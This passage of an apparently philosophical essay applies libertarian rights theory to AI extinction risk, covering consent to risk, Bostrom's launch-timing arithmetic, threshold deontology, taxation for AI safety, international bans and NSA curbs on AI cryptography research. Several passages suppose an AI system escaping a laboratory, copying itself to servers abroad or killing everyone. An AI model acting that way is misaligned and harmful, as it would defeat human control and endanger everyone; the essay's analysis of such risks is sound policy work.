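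Parents also have a stake in what happens after they die. *The Paradox of Doom* points out that having children partly makes up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk of extinction. A mother who dies in a car crash may leave a son who remembers her and carries on the family business, but extinction would kill him too. Still, parents have no right that their family line continue. A man who wants grandchildren has no claim against his daughter if she prefers not to have children. He would have a claim if somebody put Glover's pill in his drinking water, because that would interfere with his body without his consent. If an AI system killed him, it would violate his right to life whether or not he wanted grandchildren. Wanting them might only lead him to demand more money for accepting the risk.

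People might instead try to give their descendants claims through contracts or trusts. Steiner and Vallentyne think the dead have no rights, and so strictly can't leave anyone anything. But a living owner can make a gift that takes effect when she dies, provided the recipient is alive then. Suppose a woman puts a forest in trust for her great-grandchildren. If an AI system burns it down, the trustee can sue the company. If the system kills everyone, no trustee will be left to sue the company, and no great-grandchildren will be left to inherit the forest. A contract with an AI company would have the same weakness, and would bind only the companies that signed it.

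### What living people would accept

Even if future people have no rights, a developer who exposes each of 8.3 billion living people to a 1% chance of death is still accountable to all of them. This argument is much weaker if the danger is distant. Suppose a company releases a system that will do nothing until 2150 and then kill everyone. Hardly any of its victims are alive today, so a libertarian who denies rights to future people would have little reason to stop the release. People alive in 2140 could try to defend themselves, but by then they might be unable to find every copy.

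Counting only living people also makes the benefits to them more important. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. If people have *L*<sub>0</sub> years left without it and *L*<sub>1</sub> years with it if all goes well, launching it raises their life expectancy when

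(1 − *x*) × *L*<sub>1</sub> > *L*<sub>0</sub>.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy even at a 97% risk of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy only if that risk were below 33%. The table applies the same formula to people with different amounts of time left.

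| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 71% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |
| 80 | 94% | 20% |

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, and usually finds it best to delay less than ten years, or not at all if the risk is already low. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless superintelligence would also make life much better. People averse to risk should also wait longer. He notes that few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining years or killed us at once. He adds that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

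*The Economics of p(doom)* is much less favourable to taking risks for economic growth. If the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as people get richer, the paper's planner accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast the economy would grow. In one version, growth of 30% a year justifies a long-run risk of no more than about 0.009%. If the value falls more slowly, the planner accepts far more risk. Bostrom's tolerance for risk comes mainly from the hope of much longer lives, so it depends heavily on whether superintelligence could stop ageing.

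Concern for relatives also complicates the comparison. An old man with little time left might still want to wait for his granddaughter's sake, but she might want to hurry for his sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

A libertarian would object to the surgery analogy because patients can refuse surgery. By Bostrom's simplest formula, a 58-year-old with 25 years left should accept a risk of up to 98% of dying from superintelligence. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He can refuse an operation while other patients go ahead with theirs, but a superintelligence that might kill everyone puts him at risk along with the people who want it.

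The choice-prioritising theory has an awkward implication for babies, because they can't refuse. If a project had a 10% chance of killing a baby and a 90% chance of giving her 1,400 years of life, a company could argue that it was in her interests and didn't violate her rights. Her parents could reply that they, not the company, get to decide which risks she should take. They can also refuse on their own behalf, since a superintelligence that endangered their daughter would endanger them too.

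## Whether catastrophe can override individual rights

Stopping a developer who violates people's rights requires no exception to libertarian principles, any more than stopping a burglar does. But a state trying to prevent extinction might also want to coerce people who endanger nobody. Suppose it learns that somebody is secretly training a dangerous model in one of 500 warehouses. If inspectors search them all, they force their way into 499 buildings whose owners have done nothing wrong. The state might also tax people to pay for the search, or seize a company's computers to track down an escaped AI system. If rights are side constraints, such measures are wrong even if they would save everyone, unless catastrophe can override rights.

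In a footnote, Nozick wrote that he hoped largely to avoid deciding whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". His argument makes an exception for catastrophe awkward. Suppose a friend lends you a chisel on condition that you use it on stone only if you would gain more than $1,000. Nozick pointed out that a thing is still a tool even if its use is limited in this way. Similarly, if others may use a person once they have enough to gain, they are still treating her partly as a means to their ends.

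### Absolute rights and thresholds

On the strictest view, nobody may cross another person's boundary without her consent. Warren describes a looser view with three exceptions. A doctor may treat a passenger who has fainted on a plane, because she can't be asked and would surely agree. Someone fleeing an axe murderer may cut across the corner of a neighbour's land. People may also cross boundaries to prevent an imminent catastrophe, for example if "Professor Evil" has built a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about the last two exceptions.

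Warren thinks self-defence already justifies much of what the catastrophe exception is meant to allow. He would let people kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not torture an innocent child to satisfy Martian blackmailers. An AI developer who is about to kill everyone is like the scientist. The 499 warehouse owners are innocent, like the child, but searching their warehouses is much milder than torture.

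Threshold deontology is the view that rights bind until the harm of respecting them passes some very high level. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) attributes it to the legal philosopher Michael Moore. On Moore's view, you may not kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough lives are at risk, you may do so and perhaps must. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) gives the example of Janik, who discovers that nuclear bombs are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston. He can stop them only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, which will kill her. A threshold deontologist would let Janik do this and an absolutist would not, though both would forbid a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and give her organs to five dying ones.

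### The unwilling rifle owner

Most emergency measures against AI would take property rather than lives. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1995) imagines a madman about to fire on a crowd. Someone in the crowd could shoot him with a rifle within reach, but it belongs to a misanthrope who has often said that nobody may use it without his permission, even to save hundreds of lives. As Friedman understands libertarian rights theory, the crowd may not take the rifle, because its owner isn't responsible for the madman. Yet Friedman would very much hope that somebody took it, and he finds it uncomfortable to hope for an act while disapproving of whoever does it.

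Libertarians could replace the ban on coercion with the aim of minimising it, as in a "utilitarianism of rights". Friedman rejects this because he thinks it would be wrong for him to steal someone's $100 rifle to stop a thief from taking $200 from him. The aim of minimising coercion also can't justify using coercion to prevent natural disasters. If stealing a $100 device were the only way to stop an asteroid from killing everyone, the theft would still add to the world's coercion, since asteroids don't coerce anyone. Friedman would steal the device. Some libertarians told him that the owner would surely agree, since he would die too. Friedman replied that the owner might refuse if he were old, tired of life and not very fond of other people.

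Block answered that some hero would take the rifle and would owe its owner a debt, though a court would probably treat him leniently. Lester accepts this as a practical solution but thinks it leaves the theoretical problem unsolved, because Block doesn't explain why the hero may violate the owner's rights. Lester prefers to treat rights as very strong but not absolute, so one right can sometimes override another.

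Mack (2006), in *Non-Absolute Rights and Libertarian Taxation*, also doubts that property rights are absolute. He thinks someone in dire straits through no fault of her own may seize or trespass on other people's property to escape. This would cover a person who broke into a server room to switch off a system about to kill her. But Mack calls the path from such cases to taxes for rescuing people "precarious". A permission to save yourself from a particular danger is much narrower than a permission for the state to take money from everyone each year in case a danger arises.

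He later argued that consent may be unnecessary where nobody can feasibly obtain it. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* objects that doctors may operate on an unconscious patient because she would probably want them to, but not if she has refused in advance, as the owner of the rifle has.

### When the person coerced would die too

An exception is easier to defend for extinction than for the shooting, because the people whose rights are overridden are also at risk. Nozick objected to sacrificing one person for others because the victim gets no greater good in return. The misanthrope may be at no risk from the madman. But if the inspectors fail to find the dangerous model, the warehouse owners will die with everyone else, so each of them stands to gain far more from the search than he loses. Nozick acknowledged that his argument against sacrifice doesn't by itself rule out using force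 on someone for his own benefit. Ruling that out takes further steps, and a libertarian who accepts them can say that the owner is entitled to refuse a benefit. But the owner's refusal would also endanger everyone else, unlike a smoker's refusal to quit.

This argument doesn't help Janik, because the bystander gains nothing from an operation that kills her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a libertarian theory that would forbid the operation, because nobody may use another person's body, labour or talents without her consent. The theory allows you to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, because you would save the five even if the one weren't there. But it forbids people in a lifeboat to kill and eat one of the group, even if all of them will otherwise starve.

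Under this rule, a state could cut off a town's electricity to shut down an escaped AI system, even if some residents suffered, because their suffering would not be the means of stopping the system. The state could not force programmers to help. Friedman is less strict about labour. He thinks a libertarian could prefer a temporary draft to permanent conquest by a vicious enemy, but he adds that a government with the power to draft people would be much more likely to misuse that power than to need it.

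### Where the line falls

According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Alexander's basic worry is that people add thresholds arbitrarily because they are desperate to save their theory from counterexamples. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives. An official who kills one person to save 999 commits murder, but if one more person enters the danger zone, the same killing becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. It is hard to see how one more person in danger could so greatly change the rights of the person killed.

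But having no threshold is worse. It would mean that nobody may give one unwilling person a mild headache to save a billion lives.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* replies that the more stringent obligation wins both below and above the threshold. For example, the duty not to take someone's rifle may be stronger than the reason to prevent a $200 theft but weaker than the reason to prevent a massacre. One more life at stake can then change the verdict, as one more gram can tip a balance. This explains why there is a threshold but not where it is. The chapter accepts that its reply needs an account of stringency that doesn't assume the answer.

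Alexander also objects that once the threshold is reached, the theory treats the people whose sacrifice could save others as "expendable resources". Johnson answers that the constraint still applies past the threshold, and that Janik infringes the bystander's right without violating it, which should affect how he feels. She compares him with Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur who can feel excitement and pride as she saves 10,000 people by giving $1 million to charity. If Janik killed one person to save 10,001, he would save the same number on balance, but we would be disturbed if he felt as Claudia did. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse", a mixture of guilt and anguish with the knowledge that he had to act. She also thinks he will often owe reparations.

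The bystander might not care much how Janik feels about killing her. For libertarians, the reparations are better evidence than Janik's feelings that the bystander's right survives, because Janik would owe none if the right had lapsed.

The exact threshold matters little in the warehouse case. If any threshold exists, preventing the certain deaths of 8.3 billion people is surely enough to justify searching 499 innocent owners' buildings. The case is harder because nobody knows whether those deaths would happen.

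### A one per cent chance of catastrophe

Moore's threshold concerns people whom somebody can save from death or torture, and Friedman stipulates that the asteroid will hit. Counting expected deaths is one way to extend the threshold to risks. If the state may take some measure to prevent 1 million certain deaths, it may also take that measure to remove a 1% chance of extinction, which amounts to 83 million expected deaths. By the same calculation, it could act on a chance of extinction as small as about 1 in 8,300.

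Whether a measure meets a threshold of expected deaths prevented depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an escaped AI system will otherwise kill everyone, and a 5% chance that seizing a company's computers would prevent this. The seizure then lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, which prevents about 4 million expected deaths. That meets a threshold of 1 million. If the seizure had only a 1% chance of working, it would prevent about 800,000 expected deaths and would not meet the threshold.

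Counting expected deaths also brings back the problem of the home brewer and his yeast. Ignoring very small risks would spare him, but Tarsney says in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a similar cut-off, for people unsure whether an act would violate a constraint, seems arbitrary and unmotivated.

It makes more sense to demand stronger evidence for measures that the state can't undo. Suppose the state acts on 100 separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of being real. On average, 99 of its actions will be unnecessary. If it borrowed someone's computers each time, it could return them and pay for the loss. If it killed an innocent person each time, about 99 people would die for nothing, and it couldn't compensate them. Counting only expected deaths would favor both policies, even though the state can correct its mistakes only under the first.

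### What the state would owe

Under an exception for catastrophe, the emergency makes aggression permissible, and compensation is owed because an innocent person has borne the loss. Barnett's point that compensation doesn't make aggression permissible is therefore no objection to the exception.

Friedman illustrates such a debt with a starving man, lost in the woods, who breaks into a locked cabin to telephone for help and leaves an envelope with enough money to cover the damage several times over. Friedman argues on economic grounds that someone who breaks in and then reports it should have to pay for exactly the damage he did. If people had to pay less, they would break into cabins when it wasn't worth the damage, and if they had to pay more, some would keep wandering when they ought to break in.

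Under this rule, if the state took a company's computers for a month and caused $12 million in lost business and repairs, it would owe the company $12 million. That would also discourage officials from seizing computers they didn't need, at least if the money came from their own budget.

Like defenders of punitive damages, Friedman would charge wrongdoers more when they are unlikely to be caught, which suggests a penalty for secrecy. Officials who announced a search would pay ordinary damages, while an agency that hid its searches and was caught only one time in ten would pay ten times as much. If a reckless developer had caused the emergency, the state could try to recover the money from him. Otherwise taxpayers would have to pay, most of whom are as innocent as the warehouse owners.

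### Huemer's case for tyranny

The exceptions so far have been for particular emergencies, but Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, considers a danger that might never end. Though he is a libertarian, he presents it as an argument against liberty that is hard to answer, and asks readers for a good response. He can't reply that rights always take precedence, because in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* he distinguishes absolute rights from prima facie rights, which sufficiently important considerations can override. If you may steal to save someone's life, property rights aren't absolute.

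He begins with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years with 8 billion people at a time, each living for 80 years, the number of future lives is

8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion.

If extinction would mean the loss of 100 trillion present and future lives, a decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it has an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about so small a risk.

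Only about 8,300 of those expected lives belong to people alive now. A libertarian who denies that possible people have claims could still count the loss of the rest towards a threshold for overriding rights. But one of Huemer's readers pointed out that the value of future lives will then outweigh every constraint, unless adding happy people doesn't make the world better.

The same arithmetic also magnifies the harm of tyranny. Another reader, Yujiri, noted that a tyranny which made future lives worse would destroy much of the value it was meant to protect. If permanent surveillance made each of 100 trillion lives 1% worse, the loss would be equivalent to 1 trillion lives. The surveillance would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one percentage point to be worth it, which is 10,000 times the risk in Huemer's example.

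Huemer thinks that the risk will eventually be far larger than that. Technology keeps getting more powerful, cheaper and easier to use, and people can use nearly all of it to do harm. Terrorists used passenger jets as weapons on September 11, and an AI system that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to end them. He argues that if these trends continue, a single person will one day be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and that humanity will not last a year after that because somebody among 8 billion people will want to do it.

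The claim about human diversity is hard to dispute. Suppose each person has only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying to kill everyone. If all 8 billion people had the means, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be 99.97%. If only 1,000 did, the chance would be one in a million.

It is less certain that everyone will have the means of mass destruction. Past trends don't show that destruction will become easy before protection does, and one reader expected smaller disasters, such as an attack that took down the internet, to give some warning. AI currently fits Huemer's pattern only partly. Training the most capable models still takes huge data centres, but once somebody publishes a model's weights, far more people can run it.

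Huemer considers two milder solutions. Governments could tightly control only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons. He doubts this will keep working, because there will be more such technologies and nobody can foresee every way of misusing them. People could also build defences, but he thinks attack is usually cheaper. When the Soviet Union considered a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would build more missiles. A reader replied that Huemer's own book on anarchism relies on defence being cheaper. The answer probably depends on the weapon, so a general rule can't settle the matter for AI.

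The remaining option is to monitor everyone closely at all times, so that others can intervene when someone starts trying to destroy the world. Huemer says government officials especially should be monitored. Readers objected that states have been the greatest killers in history. Huemer accepted that governments create existential risks, but argued that large groups are much less likely than lone individuals to choose extinction, since almost everyone wants to live.

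That is a good reply about misuse, but it doesn't cover misalignment. A government that built a superintelligence could lose control of it even if every official wanted humanity to survive. Monitoring people for murderous intentions also wouldn't catch a well-meaning company that could make the same mistake. Inspectors need to watch the few organisations that can train the most capable models. If those organisations are imposing a serious risk, watching them requires a much smaller exception to individual rights than watching everyone.

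One reader suggested monitoring dangerous machines instead of people. Huemer answered that people would disable the software or disconnect the machine. This is a serious problem for a cheap device in someone's garage, but tampering would be easier to notice in a data centre.

### Keeping an exception narrow

Anyone who accepts an exception for catastrophe needs to keep it from making the rule meaningless. Courts face a related problem when they ask whether a restriction of a right is proportionate to its purpose. Critics say this turns rights into interests for judges to add up. Spector disagrees in *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, arguing that proportionality relies on balancing and thresholds but still gives rights great importance.

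The warehouse search shows what such limits might look like. The state should first check whether it can find the hidden model without coercing innocent people. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, so the power company might be willing to say which ten of the 500 buildings use enough. Searching the other 490 would then be unnecessary, however great the danger. In those ten, inspectors could look at the computers without reading the owners' letters, and they would have no reason to arrest anybody who let them in.

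The permission should also end when the emergency does. The man who borrows the rifle has to give it back once the madman is dead. Governments often keep emergency powers for too long, so a law could end the power to search after 90 days unless the state produced fresh evidence of danger. Owners should be able to claim compensation for broken locks and lost business without proving that the inspectors acted wrongly.

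The monitoring Huemer discusses could not meet the time limit. If anyone could destroy the world with a cheap device, the danger would last as long as people knew how to build it, so every renewal of the power to monitor would be justified. Libertarians could accept such monitoring only by giving up privacy as a right, because a permanent exception covering everyone would leave nothing of that right.

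## Defence against AI as a task of the minimal state

The minimal state needs no new function to stop dangerous AI projects. It already has police to stop attacks by people inside its territory and an army to stop attacks from outside. If a domestic company's AI project is dangerous enough to violate people's rights, shutting it down is police work, like disarming a man who is shooting at his neighbours. If a foreign government runs the project, stopping it is national defence.

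A criminal who asks an obedient model to design a pathogen is also a matter for the police, who can arrest him for attempted murder once he starts to carry out his plan. A foreign company is usually a matter for the police in its own country first, and an army has a role only if that country's government can't or won't act.

An AI system acting on its own is harder to classify. Suppose one escapes from a laboratory in Texas and runs copies of itself on rented servers in Finland and Brazil. There is nobody to arrest in either country, and destroying the copies would mean interfering with servers whose owners have done nothing wrong. The laboratory should pay for this work, but if it has gone bankrupt, someone else has to. A minimal state protects people against burglars but not against floods, so its right to tax them for the work may depend on which of these threats a runaway AI more closely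 resembles.

### Public goods and free riders

A public good is a benefit that its provider can't withhold from anyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. National defence is the usual example. A security firm can ignore a burglary at the home of someone who hasn't paid, but an army can't withhold missile defence from that home alone.

Suppose a missile shield for a town of 1 million people costs $100 million, or $100 each, and is worth $300 to each resident. A selfish resident may still refuse to pay. If enough other people pay, he gets the shield for nothing, and if too few do, his $100 is wasted. Paying makes sense for him only if the chance that his own contribution decides whether the town gets the shield is more than one in three. In a town of a million, that chance is close to zero. Someone who enjoys a public good without helping to pay for it is a free rider,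 and if everyone tries to be one, the town has no shield. The standard solution is to tax everybody.

Governments can neglect public goods too. *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that its authors' textbook uses asteroid deflection as an example partly because neither markets nor governments were providing it. *Earth Killers From Outer Space*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, repeats Posner's calculation of how much Americans would pay for such protection. If the average American would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, she should pay $3.50 to avoid the roughly 1 in 2 million chance that a large asteroid kills her that year. For 280 million Americans, that is about $1 billion a year. At the time, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids. The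 article favours government action but predicts that any planetary defence agency will exaggerate risks to get more money.

AI safety research has the same structure. If somebody publishes a reliable way to stop AI systems from escaping, every developer can use it, and everyone is safer whether or not they helped pay for it. A company that spends $1 billion to find the method gets only a small part of the benefit, and may fall behind a rival that spent as much on a better product.

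But not every public good needs a contribution from everyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between "summation" goods and "best-shot" goods, according to the Richmond Fed. Cutting greenhouse gases is a summation good, because it takes the combined efforts of many countries. Asteroid defence is a best-shot good, because one successful interception protects everybody, so a rich country with a lot to lose might pay for it alone. Discovering an AI safety method is similar, since a single laboratory or billionaire might be enough.

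Getting developers to stop is instead what Hirshleifer called a "weakest-link" good, like a sea wall that protects an island only as well as its lowest section. If nine companies give up a dangerous project and the tenth carries on, everyone is still in danger. The tenth company does more than free-ride, because exposing people to a 1% chance of death wrongs them, whereas a resident who won't pay for the missile shield only fails to help his neighbours. The state may therefore stop the company without any argument about public goods, and needs that argument only to make innocent people pay for the inspectors.

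### May a state tax people to stop an asteroid?

The law professor Sasha Volokh raised a difficulty for such taxes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011). He thinks taxation violates people's rights, but is permissible when it pays for police, courts and an army that prevent greater violations. An asteroid, like a bolt of lightning, doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights. Volokh therefore thought there was a good case that taxing people to stop an asteroid is wrong, even if the asteroid would destroy the Earth.

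Volokh allowed one exception. If news of the asteroid would cause widespread looting, the state could tax people to deflect it, because this would prevent the looters from violating rights. The exception wouldn't apply if the public didn't know about the asteroid. The economist Bryan Caplan had suggested the example to Volokh to show that his view led to absurd results. Volokh replied that such an argument doesn't work against someone "willing to be absurd", but he admitted that the conclusion made him uncomfortable.

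Many readers were less patient with Volokh's position, which the economist Brad DeLong called insane. John Q (2011), in *The Onion meets Poe's Law*, compared it to a satirical news story about Republicans who opposed asteroid defence. The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, accused Volokh of "outsmarting" his critics by embracing the absurd conclusion they had drawn from his view. Social Democracy for the 21st Century (2011) argued that natural-rights ethics does imply letting humanity die in such cases, and that we should not accept this implication for the sake of a theory with no credible justification.

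These critics show that the conclusion is hard to believe, but a libertarian still has to decide which premise to give up. The smallest concession is probably to accept an exception for catastrophe. Someone who would let Friedman steal a $100 device to stop an asteroid can also let the state collect $100 in tax for the same purpose, without accepting taxes for schools or museums.

The economist Robert Murphy objected from the other side in Mises Daily's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. He thinks taxation is theft even when it pays for the police. Volokh's rule permits some rights violations to prevent worse ones, which makes it a form of the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected. Anyone who holds that rights are side constraints needs another justification for taxes, whether they fund asteroid defence or policing.

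State action is easier to justify against AI than against an asteroid under Volokh's rule, because people build AI. Suppose a $10 tax on each of 340 million Americans funds inspections that reduce the chance of a reckless developer's system killing them all from 1% to 0.9%. The tax would prevent 340,000 killings in expectation, at $10,000 each.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody is at fault. If only negligent, reckless or intentional risks violate rights, an AI system that escapes from a careful developer is more like an asteroid, which violates no one's rights. This distinction can have strange results. For example, Volokh could support a tax-funded vaccine against a virus that a murderer designed with an AI model, but perhaps not against an identical virus that evolved in bats. In a real outbreak, officials might have to pay for the vaccine before anyone knew where the virus came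 from.

### Paying without taxes

Murphy thinks people could fund asteroid defence voluntarily. Each person would promise $100 to whichever company averted the danger, as judged by a 95% vote among a listed group of astronomers and physicists. The organisers would publish the names of those who pledged, so that others could shame anyone who could afford $100 and refused to pay. Murphy expects at least 100 million people to sign, creating a $10 billion prize. Private investors would then decide which companies to back.

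This would work less well for AI. Astronomers can see whether an asteroid is going to miss, but if a company claimed to have prevented an AI catastrophe, the judges would struggle to tell whether one would have happened without the company's work. Donors could instead offer a prize for something experts can test, such as a method of containing AI agents, but a prize can't stop a developer who wants to continue.

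Other conditional contracts take people's money only if enough people sign. In *The Limits of Government* (1991), the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguished between people who don't contribute because they fear that others won't and those who hope to benefit for free. A money-back guarantee reassures the first group, but the second is still tempted to free-ride. If 900,000 signatures are enough to buy the missile shield, a resident who expects a million people to sign can still save $100 by not signing. If the contract requires every signature, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal leaves the town undefended.

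Schmidtz also pointed out that some people who refuse to pay are honest holdouts, who don't want the good at all. A pacifist might think that the missile shield makes war more likely. Taxing her makes her pay for something that other people want. She isn't taking advantage of her neighbours, because she would rather have no shield. So showing that a public good is worth more than it costs doesn't show that the state may make everyone pay for it. With AI, the honest holdouts would include people who think that the danger is imaginary and that inspectors will only delay new medicines.

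Charity might pay for some of the work. Centauri Dreams' *private funding for asteroid telescope* (2012) reports that the B612 Foundation planned to build a space telescope with private money to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The telescope was never launched because the foundation didn't raise enough money. AI safety research is easier to fund this way because donors can pay for one researcher at a time, while a telescope must be fully funded before it can find any asteroids.

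Anarchists would leave defence to competing protection firms. Suppose stopping a dangerous laboratory would cost $10 billion and be worth $100 billion to the public. A firm that protects a fifth of the population could provide its customers with $20 billion worth of safety. But if it tried to charge them for it, they could switch to a cheaper firm that contributed nothing and be just as safe from the laboratory. Friedman, an anarchist himself, calls national defence "the hard problem" in *The Machinery of Freedom*. He would rather pay taxes to Washington than to Moscow, so he would keep that last remnant of government if there were no other way to provide defence.

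Some libertarians think public funding would make matters worse. Mises Wire argues that government grants would lead scientists to work on officials' favourite ways of stopping an asteroid instead of looking for the best one. This is a reasonable worry about AI safety, where researchers disagree about which methods will work, but it is a better argument for several sources of money than for no public money. A libertarian who accepts taxes for this purpose can still oppose drafting programmers. In Cato Unbound's *Seeing Red* (2013), Jason Kuznicki calls taxes at best a necessary evil and holds that conscription is always worse.

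### Dangerous projects in other countries

Stopping every dangerous project at home won't protect a state's citizens if somebody abroad builds superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposes that the major powers announce that they will treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their lives and are ready to act in self-defence. They would sign a treaty and monitor one another. If a country insisted on going ahead, they might use military force, even at the risk of war.

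In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky proposes gathering the specialised chips that run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the United States and China should tell North Korea to shut it down, and destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if North Korea refused. He thinks such a warning would make force predictable and avoidable, like the force behind tax law, and hopes nobody would have to use it.

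Natural rights apply across borders. A woman in Lyon has the same right not to be killed by a company in Osaka as by one in Paris, and her government may defend her against either. But the people in Osaka haven't agreed to its laws or joined its scheme of protection, so it may stop them from endangering its citizens but may not tax them or otherwise govern them. Their own government can't cancel their rights by signing a treaty. France may therefore stop a training run that might kill everyone, but it probably has no right to confiscate a Japanese weather forecaster's chips.

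The two countries may also disagree about whether a project is dangerous. Nozick discussed a similar problem between protection firms in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose one firm wants to punish another firm's client, and the client's firm thinks he is innocent. The firms may fight, but if they are evenly matched, they will probably agree to let a third party judge such cases. A treaty could likewise appoint inspectors whom both sides trust. This would be fairer than letting each country judge its own case, and much safer between countries with nuclear weapons.

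Defensive measures can also endanger people who threaten nobody. Reason's article reports a warning from the former astronaut Russell Schweickart about deflecting asteroids. As engineers gradually pushed an asteroid off course, its predicted impact point would move across the Earth's surface. China might ask why it should risk being hit by an asteroid originally heading for Europe. An air strike on a data centre could likewise endanger its cleaners and neighbours. In his essay *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard permitted force against aggressors but not the killing of innocent people in the process, and he condemned nuclear weapons because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. Destroying an empty building after a warning could meet his standard, but bombing the engineers' homes at night would also kill their families.

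The book's website cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Under Nozick's test for pre-emptive attack, however, a superintelligence project could be a more justifiable target than a bomb factory, because someone must still decide to use a bomb before it kills anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill its makers too, so they expect countries to cooperate. They concede that a government might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But 5% was the median answer on most versions of AI Impacts' question to AI researchers, so a government that believed those researchers could well be tempted. Other states would still have a right to stop it, but they would be more likely to have to fight.

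Whether they should fight depends on how much a war would achieve. Suppose an attack on a nuclear power has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. If the attack removed a 5% chance of extinction, it would prevent 415 million expected deaths. But as Yudkowsky says, a ban has to work everywhere. If other countries would soon build the same system and the attack lowered the risk only to 4.95%, it would prevent about 4 million expected deaths, fewer than the 5 million it would cause.

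### Building AI for defence

Officials can use the same premise to argue for building AI faster. They may say that if a foreign superintelligence would threaten citizens' lives, the state has to build one first.

The Pentagon is already reorganising itself around autonomous weapons, though mostly much simpler ones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memo of November 30, a new command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027. It would unite the military's scattered drone programmes, and its mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

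A minimal state may properly buy cheap drones to shoot down an invader's drones. These mainly endanger the people they are aimed at, though a libertarian might worry about who would control them. A superintelligence that might escape endangers the state's own citizens and everyone in neutral countries. Self-defence doesn't justify putting them at risk, just as it didn't excuse Smith, in Rothbard's example, for hitting a bystander. A government that exposes people to a 1% chance of death wrongs them just as a company would, even if it is trying to protect them.

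An official could reply that leaving the rival to build would be more dangerous. Suppose a rival's project has a 5% chance of killing everyone, while the state's own project has a 2% chance and would make the rival give up. Building it would reduce the total risk, but a farmer in Malawi has agreed to neither risk, and side constraints forbid wronging him merely to prevent a greater wrong. A threshold deontologist might allow it as a last resort, after the state had tried to negotiate a halt. But the rival may use the same argument. If both countries build and the risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 6.9%, higher than if either had built alone.

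Defensive technology can also be used to attack. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* points out that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Similarly, an AI system that could hunt down escaped copies of another system on the world's computers would be good at breaking into those computers for other reasons.

### The NSA and cryptography research

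In December 2026, reporters revealed that the US government had been slowing some AI research on national security grounds. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

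VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused, while Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that all three had. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

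Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, objects to slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing weaknesses, but argues that cryptography became strong because people kept trying to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

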